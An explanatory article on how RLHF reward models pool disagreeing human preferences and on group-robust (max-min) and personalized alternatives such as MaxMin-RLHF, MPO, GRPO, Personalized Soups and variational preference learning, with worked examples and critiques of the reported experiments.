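# Personalized and group-robust reward models in RLHF

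## How one reward model averages over people who disagree

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and the language model then trains to produce responses that score well. Developers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit one global reward model. This works when people want roughly the same thing, but when they disagree, the model still gives each response a single score that applies to everyone.

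Since about 2023, researchers have proposed replacing the single reward. Some proposals fit a reward to each group of users and protect whichever group fares worst, while others infer a reward for each user. Both respond to how training on pooled preferences treats disagreement, which can be derived with a little mathematics.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual recipe has three steps, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied to a general assistant, OpenAI's InstructGPT. First, contractors wrote example answers and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Second, labelers ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its reward. Researchers call the language model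 at this stage the policy because it is a rule for assigning probabilities to responses. About 40 contractors supplied the labels, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

The second step needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model:

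P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance of preferring A, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimizing, over all comparisons, the sum of

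−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

A comparison that the reward model gets right by a margin of 2 adds 0.13 to this loss, and one it gets wrong by the same margin adds 2.13.

In the third step the policy π maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gave several reasons for the penalty, including that it preserves some variety in the output and keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. The best policy under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. When β is small, a modest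 difference in reward therefore produces a very large difference in behaviour.

### Noise and lasting disagreement

The Bradley–Terry model allows for random slips. Under the model, a person whose rewards for two responses differ by 2 will still pick the worse one 12% of the time. But it doesn't account for preference heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between people in which responses they prefer. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, saying that the model handles independent random noise but fails when users' underlying rewards diverge.

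Real data contain plenty of both, and it is hard to say how much of each. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers evidence of lasting disagreement from the individual labels in two datasets that had several annotators per comparison. On about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Strong preferences on opposite sides were rarer, at 11% and 15% of pairs. In samples the researchers read from the broader set of disputes, answer length was the most common cause of disagreement (38% and 44% of cases), and outright errors in a response played a part in 14% and 24%. Bradley–Terry reward models trained on the same data scored the disputed pairs about as decisively as the agreed ones. The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text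 and did not ask the same annotators again, so some of what looks like taste could be chance.

Studies that ask people to repeat comparisons find that their choices vary a good deal by chance. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If every choice were independent and equally reliable, people would pick their own favourite about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a perfect model of each person could then match only about 80% of their answers. The sample is tiny, but this estimate is a useful reference for judging any method that claims to predict individuals.

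Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that anyone personalizing a reward model should first check that the annotators have stable preferences. One annotator in their data rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When two prompts differed only in wording, the same person's harm ratings for them were more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. They also raise a harder case, in which one annotator consistently reads "helpful" as informative and another reads it as emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a fault in the instructions and would fix it by rewriting them. That seems right for some tasks, though a person who reads "helpful" as informative may well want informative answers too.

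### What pooling does to a divided population

Suppose that 80% of users give a detailed answer a reward of 2 and a short answer 0, and the other 20% give the reverse. A member of the majority picks the detailed answer with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.881, and a member of the minority with probability 0.119. In the pooled data, the chance of preferring the detailed answer is

0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 ≈ 0.73.

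A single reward model matches this by scoring the detailed answer about 0.99 above the short one, because σ(0.99) ≈ 0.73. The true gap is 2 for most people and −2 for the rest, so the model's gap matches nobody's. The same 73% would come from a population in which everyone mildly prefers detail and sometimes chooses the short answer by mistake, and the loss would be the same for both populations.

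The policy is then trained on this reward gap of 0.99. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 1, the trained policy gives the detailed answer 73% of the time. It still gives short answers, but at random rather than to the people who want them. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of the detailed answer rise to about 20,000 to 1. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that small errors can be magnified in this way. They also note that many developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model, which in this example would delete the minority from the data.

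Now add a compromise answer, moderately detailed, worth 1.4 to both groups.

| Answer | Reward to the 80% | Reward to the 20% | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Short | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Compromise | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Maximizing the average reward selects the detailed answer, which averages 1.6 against 1.4 for the compromise. A worst-group objective, also called max-min, trains the policy to maximize the reward of whichever group currently fares worst. It selects the compromise, which gives the worse-off group 1.4, whereas the detailed answer gives it 0. Tossing a coin between the detailed and short answers would give each group an average of 1, which is worse for both than the compromise. With per-user rewards and a policy that can act on them, everyone gets 2.

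Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data and a reward free to take any value, the pooled fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule, rather than by average reward. The Borda count of a response is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. In the example, the detailed answer wins 64% of its comparisons with the other two answers, the compromise 58% and the short answer 28%, so the detailed answer ranks first by both Borda count and average reward.

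The pooled reward and the average reward can rank responses differently when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the pooled reward scores this information lower. The average reward would favour including it, since it helps poorer students a great deal and barely inconveniences the others. They also proved that no method using only anonymous comparisons can always recover the ranking by average reward, so more data of the same kind would not fix the problem.

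A single reward model averages over disagreement largely because preference data is anonymous. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, with one comparison per person, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of types under mild structural conditions. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter finding, that identifying hidden types of annotator requires rankings of three or more responses. The requirements depend on the assumptions, but in both cases the developer has to collect more than isolated, anonymous comparisons.

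Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It still has the same aggregation problem, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, because it only replaces the explicit reward with an implicit reward difference.

### The impossibility result

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves a theorem about how badly a group can fare under this averaging. The argument starts from the pooled loss, which is lowest when the predicted preferences equal the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback, η. The 0.73 above is such an average.

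For a single pair of answers, the distance between two groups is the difference in their chances of choosing the first answer, which is 0.881 − 0.119 = 0.762 in the example. The pooled prediction's distance from each group is this difference times the share of people outside that group. It is therefore 0.8 × 0.762 ≈ 0.61 from the minority and 0.2 × 0.762 ≈ 0.15 from the majority.

With more than two groups, the theorem uses a distinctiveness term ε, which is the distance between a reference group and the group in question, minus the reference group's largest distance from any other group. The pooled prediction then differs from the group's preferences by at least ε(1 − η). Because there is a limit to how fast predicted preferences change with the reward model's parameters, the parameters must be wrong for that group by at least a fixed multiple of ε(1 − η).

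The alignment gap is the amount a group loses when it gets the pooled policy instead of one trained for it alone. The loss is measured with the group's own reward, including the KL penalty. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this gap has a lower bound, which rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share shrinks.

The printed theorem makes the bound proportional to ε(1 − η), but the proof does not support that. The appendix bounds the gap by the square of the parameter error, then substitutes the earlier result, squaring the constant in the denominator but not ε(1 − η). Squaring both gives a bound proportional to ε²(1 − η)². Neither ε nor 1 − η exceeds 1, so the corrected bound is weaker. For the minority in the example, it is 0.37 instead of 0.61, before constants. The corrected bound still rises with ε and falls with η.

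The theorem also leans on some strong assumptions:

- Rewards are linear in a fixed set of features.
- Data are unlimited.
- ε is above zero. If two minority groups sit equally far from the reference group, ε can be zero, and the theorem gives no bound even though both groups may do badly.
- A single reward can reproduce the mixture. With two answers it always can. With the compromise included it can't quite: the pooled choices imply gaps of 0.23 (detailed over compromise) and 0.91 (compromise over short), which add up to 1.13, while the direct comparison of detailed with short implies 0.99.

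The theorem is best read as an explanation of which groups lose out and why. It doesn't estimate how much they lose in practice, because the constants in the bound depend on quantities that nobody measures for a deployed model.

"Impossibility" here refers to training with one reward. Learning a separate reward for each group removes the error in the reward model, but as Chakraborty and colleagues say, this doesn't settle what a single policy should do with several rewards. If a policy that doesn't know who is asking chooses between the two original answers and gives the detailed one with probability p, the majority falls 2(1 − p) short of its best outcome and the minority falls 2p short, for a total of 2 whatever p is. A compromise answer, where one exists, can reduce the total (to 1.2 in the example, 0.6 for each group), and a worst-group objective determines how the rest is divided between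 the groups. Eliminating the shortfall for both groups requires a policy that gives different people different answers.

### Detecting disagreement without knowing whose it is

A more modest approach keeps one reward model but trains it to estimate how much people disagree about each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this with distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a distribution of scores for each response, for instance as a mean and a variance. Training adjusts the distributions until random draws from them reproduce the recorded choices. In the example, an ideal model would give the detailed answer a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the compromise a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of zero. A cautious developer could then score each response by the low end of its distribution, which would select the compromise without anyone having identified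 the groups.

The main test used a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with the labels identifying the two groups removed. The responses themselves accounted for 0.89 of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. This fell to 0.53 when the researchers combined the two, so the method did detect that information was missing. Scoring responses by the bottom of the range also helped against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer on 25% of them, compared with 13% when responses were scored by the bottom of the range, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Conflict between two opposed sets of instructions is easier to detect than ordinary differences of taste. On real disputes between annotators, Zhang and colleagues found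 that their own distributional reward models were also better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed about from pairs they agreed on.

A wide spread can still come from people who disagree or from people who are erratic, since the framework counts both as hidden context. Poddar and colleagues object that the method captures uncertainty about the reward but cannot predict a particular user's reward. For example, it can flag the detailed answer as divisive without being able to identify whether the current user is one of the 20%. To do that, a reward model needs some of that user's own choices as input, and latent-variable reward models are designed to use them.

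## Training for the worst-off group, and who defines the groups

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF in response to their impossibility result. It gives each group of users its own reward model but trains one policy for everyone, using the worst-group objective. The developer needs to know in advance how many groups to look for and which comparisons came from the same person, but not who belongs to which group.

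### Sorting users, then training the policy

The sorting relies on expectation-maximization, a standard procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing (here, each user's group). It starts with one reward model per group and repeats two steps:

1. For each user, calculate the probability of all that user's choices under each reward model, and assign the user to the model that makes them most probable.
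2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of its own users.

Suppose the two reward models in the example of detailed and short answers already match the two groups. A user picks the short answer twice and the detailed answer once. These choices have a probability of 0.881² × 0.119 ≈ 0.092 under the minority's model and 0.119² × 0.881 ≈ 0.012 under the majority's, so the rule assigns the user to the minority. It would misplace about 12% of people with one comparison per user, and about 4% with three. In practice the reward models start out wrong and have to improve as the group assignments do, and expectation-maximization can settle on a poor division.

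Policy training is also a loop. In each iteration, the algorithm estimates every group's expected reward under the current policy, picks the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

In the example, a policy that mostly gives detailed answers leaves the minority worst off, so the next updates favour short answers and, somewhat less strongly, the compromise. Once short answers become too common, the majority is worst off, and the updates favour detailed answers and the compromise. Over equal numbers of both kinds of update, the compromise is worth 1.4 on average, while detailed and short answers are each worth 1, so the policy drifts towards the compromise.

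### What the experiments found

The smaller test used GPT-2 and film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled 80% of the preference pairs, to simulate a majority that wants positive reviews. The other 20% favoured the shorter review, to simulate a minority that wants short ones. Standard RLHF on the pooled pairs produced positive but long text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. This is an easy case, because a review can be both and neither group cared about what the other wanted.

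In the larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used Tulu2-7B, an open chat model, and groups with conflicting preferences. They took the data from Jang and colleagues' work on Personalized Soups, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. In P1, group A wants answers an elementary school student could understand, and group B wants answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. P2 sets concise answers against exhaustive ones, and P3 sets friendly, funny answers against unfriendly ones. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. With the number of groups set to two, the algorithm had sorted every user correctly after four rounds. Real users would be harder to sort, since all the simulated users in a group followed the same one-sentence instruction.

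The researchers also trained single reward models on P1 with different proportions of the two groups. With equal numbers, the model's accuracy was 0.668 on group A and 0.704 on group B. At 2:1 in favour of A, accuracy on B fell to 0.488, and at 10:1 it was 0.42, worse than guessing. Most of the drop therefore came with a fairly mild imbalance. Accuracy on A stayed above 0.71 at all the unequal ratios.

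The team then compared the trained policies with the original Tulu2-7B, using GPT-4 to judge the responses by each group's preference. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each policy won.

| Preferences | Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | A | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| P1 | B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| P2 | A | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
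| P2 | B | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| P3 | A | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| P3 | B | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

At a 10:1 ratio, MaxMin-RLHF raises group B's win rate by 10 to 15 points over the single reward model, without lowering group A's. But the test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The gains for group B are suggestive mainly because they appear in all three datasets.

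The 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, since the setup description indicates that MaxMin-RLHF's reward models were also trained on an even mix of users. There, its lead for group B shrinks to 8, 2 and 3 points, well within the noise. So the experiments give decent evidence that an unbalanced pool hurts the minority, but they can't separate the effect of the worst-group objective from that of balancing the data.

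The P3 results are also a little odd, because the same policy beat the original model whether the judge favored friendliness or unfriendliness. Unless the prompts told the policy which style to use, some of the gain probably comes from better general quality or chance.

### Comparing one group's reward with another's

To find the worst-off group, the algorithm has to compare rewards between groups, and preference data alone can't support that comparison. Adding 3 to all of the minority's rewards would leave the Bradley–Terry model's predictions unchanged. In the running example, the minority's rewards would then be 3 for the detailed answer, 5 for the short one and 4.4 for the compromise. The lowest group reward would be 2 for the detailed answer, 0 for the short one and 1.4 for the compromise, so the worst-group objective would select the detailed answer, which the minority likes least.

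*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this objection. If a rule for combining the groups' rewards must rank responses the same way under every set of rewards consistent with the preference data, then under weak conditions it must be a weighted sum of those rewards, possibly plus a constant. This excludes max-min, and the paper recommends the average across users instead. Adding 3 to the minority's rewards raises every answer's average by 0.6, which doesn't change the ranking.

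Averaging rewards across people also has a comparison problem, because the model infers the size of a reward gap from how consistently people choose. If two people care equally, the one who answers more carefully gets larger estimated rewards and so counts for more in the average. Estimating the average also takes more than anonymous comparisons, but Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can be approximately corrected if each comparison comes with a second one from the same person.

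A defender of max-min can reply that the method only needs a sensible zero point for each group. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, supply one. They warn that if one group's reward is lower than everyone else's for every answer, the worst-group objective will attend to that group alone, and they replace each reward r(y) with

r(y) − β log E[e^(r/β)],

where the expectation is over the starting model's answers. Any added constant cancels. The subtracted term is also the best value of the KL-penalized objective that a group could get from a policy trained for it alone. The worst-off group is therefore the one with the largest alignment gap, meaning the one that loses most by sharing a policy. This seems like the most defensible version of max-min, although it still depends on the scale of each group's rewards. The published MaxMin-RLHF algorithm has no such step.

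MPO (mixing preference optimization) is also much cheaper to train. The developer trains one policy per preference, for instance with DPO, and combines them afterwards without further reinforcement learning. The combined policy gives each response a probability proportional to

π₁(y)^λ₁ × π₂(y)^λ₂ × …

The weights λ add up to 1, and a short optimization chooses them to satisfy the worst-group objective. Wang and colleagues measured win rates against the starting model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on three preferences (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) and reported the lowest of the three. With β at 0.5, this was 53.1% for MPO, 50.0% for an equal average of the three models' weights and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With β at 0.1, the figures were 46.3%, 44.8% and 44.6%, so every method did worse than the starting model on at least one preference.

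MaxMin-RLHF may have been at a disadvantage in this test because it used off-the-shelf reward models, while MPO used policies trained on the preference data. The three preferences also represented qualities of an answer rather than actual groups of people. In practice, MPO has to keep all the separate policies in memory, and it assumes that someone has already sorted the annotators by preference.

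Measuring how badly the model predicts each group's choices also avoids the problem of the missing zero point. This loss depends only on reward differences, so adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change it. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu et al., 2024) uses this approach with a version of DPO. (The method is called GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm with the same initials.) The developer specifies the groups in advance and adds the group's name or description to each prompt. Training gives each group a weight, increases it multiplicatively when the group's loss is high, and scales the policy updates by these weights.

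The policy receives the group's name as input, so it can answer each group differently instead of giving them all a compromise answer. The worst-group objective then determines which group gets more of the training effort.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It lowered the worst group's loss and raised its accuracy compared with the ordinary version. Two countries started with poor accuracy, and the method gave them more weight during training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, one of the two was Japan, which had the most data of the five, so the worst-served group need not be small. They also report no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

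A high loss can also mean that a group's choices are inconsistent. People who choose at random produce a loss of 0.69 per comparison even under the best possible model, against 0.37 for people whose choices reflect a reward gap of 2 between the responses. The algorithm would keep giving weight to the random choosers even though no training could lower their loss.

### What a small group may ask of everyone else

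If the minority in the running example shrinks from 20% of users to 0.1%, the worst-group objective still selects the compromise. Out of every 1,000 users, 999 then lose 0.6 each so that one can gain 1.4.

Chakraborty and colleagues defend the objective by citing the egalitarian rule, from Amartya Sen's work on social choice, that society should maximize the minimum utility. An egalitarian would compare the people one at a time. The person who gains starts from nothing and gains more than anyone else loses, and it isn't obvious why a claim should be weaker because few people share it.

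More preference data would not settle this disagreement, as an example from Shirali and colleagues shows. Three equally common types of user read summaries. One type values long summaries at 4 and short ones at 0, another does the reverse, and the third values both at 0. All three value medium summaries at 1. Long and short summaries have the highest average reward, at 1.33 each against 1 for medium. Pooled training favours medium summaries, which Shirali and colleagues criticize as "mediocrity promotion". Max-min would also favour them, since only medium summaries give every user at least 1.

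Ramesh and colleagues concede that max-min may be too conservative and offer a parameter that lets developers balance worst-group against average performance, though they leave open how to set it. The problem is harder when the worst-off group wants something harmful or abusive, because the objective will give that group the most weight unless someone decides to exclude it.

### Who defines the groups

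MaxMin-RLHF takes the number of groups as an input, and this number can determine the result. Suppose the 80% who prefer detailed answers are less uniform than they looked. Seven in eight of them get 1.6 from the compromise and the rest get nothing from it, so the average for the 80% is still 1.4. If we ignore the KL penalty, the same people with the same preferences can end up with three different policies:

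- With one group, the policy gives the detailed answer, which has the highest average.
- With two groups, it gives the compromise.
- With three groups, counting the people who dislike the compromise separately, it tosses a coin between the detailed and short answers. This gives every group 1, whereas always giving any one answer leaves some group with 0.

Instead of assigning people to groups, the developer can learn membership from the data and pick the number of groups that best predicts held-out choices. This helps, but the division that predicts best is not necessarily the fairest. Giving a tiny minority its own group barely improves overall prediction, so the people the method should protect may never get one.

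Another reply is that no neutral option exists. An and Du (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training loss is already a rule for combining preferences, whether or not its designers acknowledge it. Pooling everyone is itself a choice to use one group. That's true, but it doesn't help designers decide how many groups to use.

Developers could instead use groups that people already recognize, such as nationality, age or gender. Members of these groups can object to how a model treats them, while people in a statistical cluster may not know the cluster exists. But this approach still averages preferences within each group. Ramesh and colleagues treated the most popular answer in each country as the preferred one, which left out the views of everyone there who chose a different answer.

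How much this matters depends on how well demographics predict what individuals want, and the evidence so far suggests that they predict it poorly:

- *ExpertIVS* (2026) used language models to simulate individuals' answers to values surveys in 12 countries. When the model already had a written account of a person's values, removing the demographics lowered accuracy only from 90.78% to 90.54%.
- *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) tested whether telling a model about a person's demographics brings its judgements closer to human annotators'. Gender was one of the few attributes that ever helped, and it moved one model's agreement score from 0.347 to 0.350. Giving all the attributes together made every model substantially worse.
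- *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) found that age, gender, education and job details gave little help in predicting most workplace attitudes, with exceptions such as job satisfaction.

Demographics may still matter despite these results, because the first concerns what demographics add to much richer information, and the second partly measures how badly models use them. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), younger people rating chatbot answers marked toxic ones down more heavily than older people did, with strong statistical support, while men and women showed no clear difference. But even when group averages differ, people within each group can disagree a great deal, so a policy that serves the average member of every demographic group well could still serve many individuals badly.

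### Juries of modelled individuals

Some proposals from 2026 drop fixed groups and model individual people instead. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) fits a small reward model to each annotator and assembles a jury of these models. The language model generates several answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Adding a constant to a juror's rewards or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change the ranking, so the method doesn't need to compare rewards between people.

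The designer still has to choose the jurors and the voting rule. Freedman varied both, using simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries with hand-written moral weights for each period. The jurors voted on three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, under four voting rules. In seven of the nine pairings of century and question, a single-century jury chose the same winner under every rule. Mixed juries did so for only one of the three questions. On gender equality, two rules most often elected the 16th-century jury's favourite answer and the other two elected the 20th century's. The jurors were invented and there were only three questions, so this is more an illustration than a test, but it makes sense that the voting rule matters most when the jurors disagree.

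Using a representative jury also removes the guarantee to the worst-off group. In the running example, 80% of the jurors would rank the detailed answer first, and it would win under all four of Freedman's rules.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, keep the concern for the worst-off but apply it to individuals. They address an earlier decision, namely whose preferences to collect when a developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons and an AI model guesses the rest. Each person's utility U is a score for how accurately the labels represent their preferences, which puts everyone on a common scale. The method then spends the labelling budget to maximize the weighted sum of

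(U + ε)^ρ / ρ,

where ε is a small constant. Setting ρ to 1 maximizes the weighted average, and a sufficiently negative ρ gives max-min. At the setting they tested, with ρ at −5 and ε at 0.5, a small improvement for someone at 0.7 counts about 2.5 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.9. The developer can also name a priority group, whose members counted double in this setting.

With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the method closed 75–86% of the gap in average preference prediction between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels. The people and their preferences were synthetic, and the priority group was a random tenth of the people. In a real application, the developer would have to choose that group, so Ding and colleagues make the choice explicit but do not settle who should make it.

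## Giving each user a reward: merged policies and inferred preferences

To give each person in the running example their preferred answer, a policy needs information about what that person wants. In some methods, users declare their preferences in words, while other methods infer them from a handful of choices between responses. Declaring preferences is simpler and lets users decide what to reveal about themselves, but it only works for preferences that people can state and that the developer has prepared for.

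### Merging policies for declared preferences

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim et al., 2023) trains one policy for each preference a user might declare. It uses the six preferences behind the P1–P3 data, which form three opposing pairs, so choosing one from each pair gives eight possible combinations. GPT-4 supplies the training comparisons, judging responses by one preference at a time, and reinforcement learning then produces the six policies from the chat model Tulu-7B.

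Suppose a user asks for simple, concise and friendly answers. The system takes the three matching specialists and averages their weights:

θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃

Here θ stands for all of a network's parameters, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1. This is called parameter merging, and it needs no further training. It isn't guaranteed to work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging two models' parameters doesn't average their behaviour. In practice it often works for models that were trained from the same starting point.

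The paper's main baseline, prompted multi-objective training, trains a single policy on every combination of preferences. Each prompt states three preferences, and the reward is the average of the response's scores on them. With n opposing pairs of preferences, 2n specialists must be trained to cover 2ⁿ combinations. Three pairs require 6 specialists for 8 combinations, and ten pairs require 20 for 1,024.

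Jang and colleagues tested this by adding two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. Merging needed only two new policies, while the prompted policy had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the merged models in 59.1% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. If a prompted policy could generalize to combinations it hadn't seen in training, the amount of training it needs would grow more slowly than exponentially.

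The main evaluation used 50 prompts and all eight original combinations. Judges compared two responses on each of the three preferences, and the response that was preferred on more of them won overall. The table gives each method's average win rate (%) against the other five.

| Method | GPT-4 judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 55.2 | 55.3 |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.5 | 58.7 |
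| Imitating the preferred responses | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Prompting without training | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Unmodified Tulu-7B | 44.0 | 42.4 |

GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups first, while the 24 human judges ranked prompted training first. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also labelled the training data, so it was partly checking the models against its own earlier judgements. The 50 test prompts were also used to choose which version of each trained policy to keep, which may inflate the trained methods' scores. On this evidence, the reason to prefer merging is that it takes less compute, not that it gives better answers.

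When GPT-4 judged only which response was better in general, ordinary RLHF won most often, and the personalized merged models did about as well as unmodified Tulu-7B.

Another difficulty with declared preferences, as Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoRe*, is that people find it hard to say exactly what weights they want. Someone may know that they like friendly answers but not whether friendliness should count for 0.2 or 0.5. Choosing between two responses is much easier.

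### Inferring preferences from choices

Variational preference learning (VPL), the method Poddar and colleagues propose, starts from a few of the user's comparisons. A network called the encoder turns them into a latent variable z, a vector of numbers that stands for that user's preferences. The reward model receives z along with the response, so the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

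Nobody specifies what the numbers in z mean. During training, the encoder processes several comparisons from one person, and the reward model has to predict another choice by the same person. This works only if z captures something that the person's choices have in common. As with MaxMin-RLHF, the developer needs to know which comparisons each person made but nothing else about the person.

The encoder outputs a probability distribution q over possible values of z, because a few choices rarely settle what someone wants. For example, the user from the previous section picked the short answer twice and the detailed answer once. MaxMin-RLHF assigns this user to the minority outright. Bayes' rule also accounts for the minority being only 20% of users, and gives a 65% probability that this user belongs to it. VPL's encoder learns to approximate this kind of calculation. Its distribution is a single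 Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions), which fits poorly when the plausible values of z form two separate clusters.

Training maximizes

E[log σ(r(preferred, z) − r(rejected, z))] − κ · KL(q ‖ p),

where the expectation is over z drawn from q. The expectation rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices. The KL term penalizes the encoder for moving q away from p, a distribution that is the same for everyone and describes a user who hasn't answered anything yet. Without this penalty, the encoder could give each training user an isolated spot in the space, with no sensible rewards in between for new users. The number κ sets the strength of the penalty. With κ at 1, the objective is a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded choices, which is too hard to compute directly because it requires averaging over every possible z.

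A policy that receives z can learn to behave differently for different users. But the learned rewards can have very different scales for different values of z, and users with large rewards would dominate the training. Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with a win probability, the average chance that the user would prefer the response to others sampled from the data. In the running example, when each answer is compared with the other two, a minority user's win probabilities are 0.76 for the short answer, 0.58 for the compromise and 0.16 for the detailed answer. This rescaling, which amounts to a Borda count for one person, also removes the arbitrary zero point that causes problems for max-min.

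VPL also uses the distribution q to choose which questions to ask. It estimates how much the answers to each candidate set of questions would reveal about z, then asks the most informative set. In the running example, a choice between the detailed and short answers separates the groups well, because 88% of the majority and 12% of the minority would pick the detailed one. Replacing the short answer with the compromise separates them less well, because 65% and 20% would pick the detailed one. In simulated control tasks, choosing questions this way gave the same performance with half as many answers from the user.

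The language experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored on several qualities. Poddar and colleagues created two types of synthetic user, one who always prefers the more helpful response and one who always prefers the more honest one. They kept only pairs of responses on which the two types disagree, about 4,000 for each type. A single reward cannot succeed on these pairs, because either ranking is right for one type and wrong for the other. With GPT-2, the single reward scored 49.8%, while VPL, given eight of the user's answers, scored 74.8%. With Llama 2-7B, the single reward scored 47.2% and VPL 76.4%. With GPT-2 and four types of user, the scores were 53.5% and 61.5%.

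VPL still beat the single reward when the researchers flipped a quarter of the answers given to the encoder. When every user had the same preference, the two performed about equally (77.2% for VPL and 77.0% for the single reward).

These results show that the encoder can identify which of a few fixed rules produced a set of answers. Real people don't follow one rule, and their answers wouldn't all come from a fixed pool of survey questions, as the answers in these experiments did. For language, Poddar and colleagues trained only reward models. The policies they trained navigated mazes and moved objects with simulated robots. Testing a personalized language policy is harder because, as Bose and colleagues note, the people whose choices are in a dataset aren't available to judge new responses.

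### When the reward model ignores the user

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL is prone to posterior collapse, in which the reward model learns to ignore z and every user gets the same reward. On their four-type version of the UltraFeedback data, using Llama-3.2-3B, VPL scored 57.0%, no better than a single reward model at 57.1%. None of the numbers in z varied noticeably from one user to another.

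The two parts of the objective can combine to produce this failure. Early in training, z is mostly noise because the encoder has not yet learned to compress long texts into a useful vector. The prompt and response alone predict many choices, so the reward model learns to rely on them. Once it ignores z, changing the encoder no longer improves the predictions, and only the KL penalty still affects the encoder. The penalty is lowest when q equals p for every user, which removes whatever information z contained.

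In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) observed the same collapse outside language models, in simulated control tasks with many possible states and long sequences of actions.

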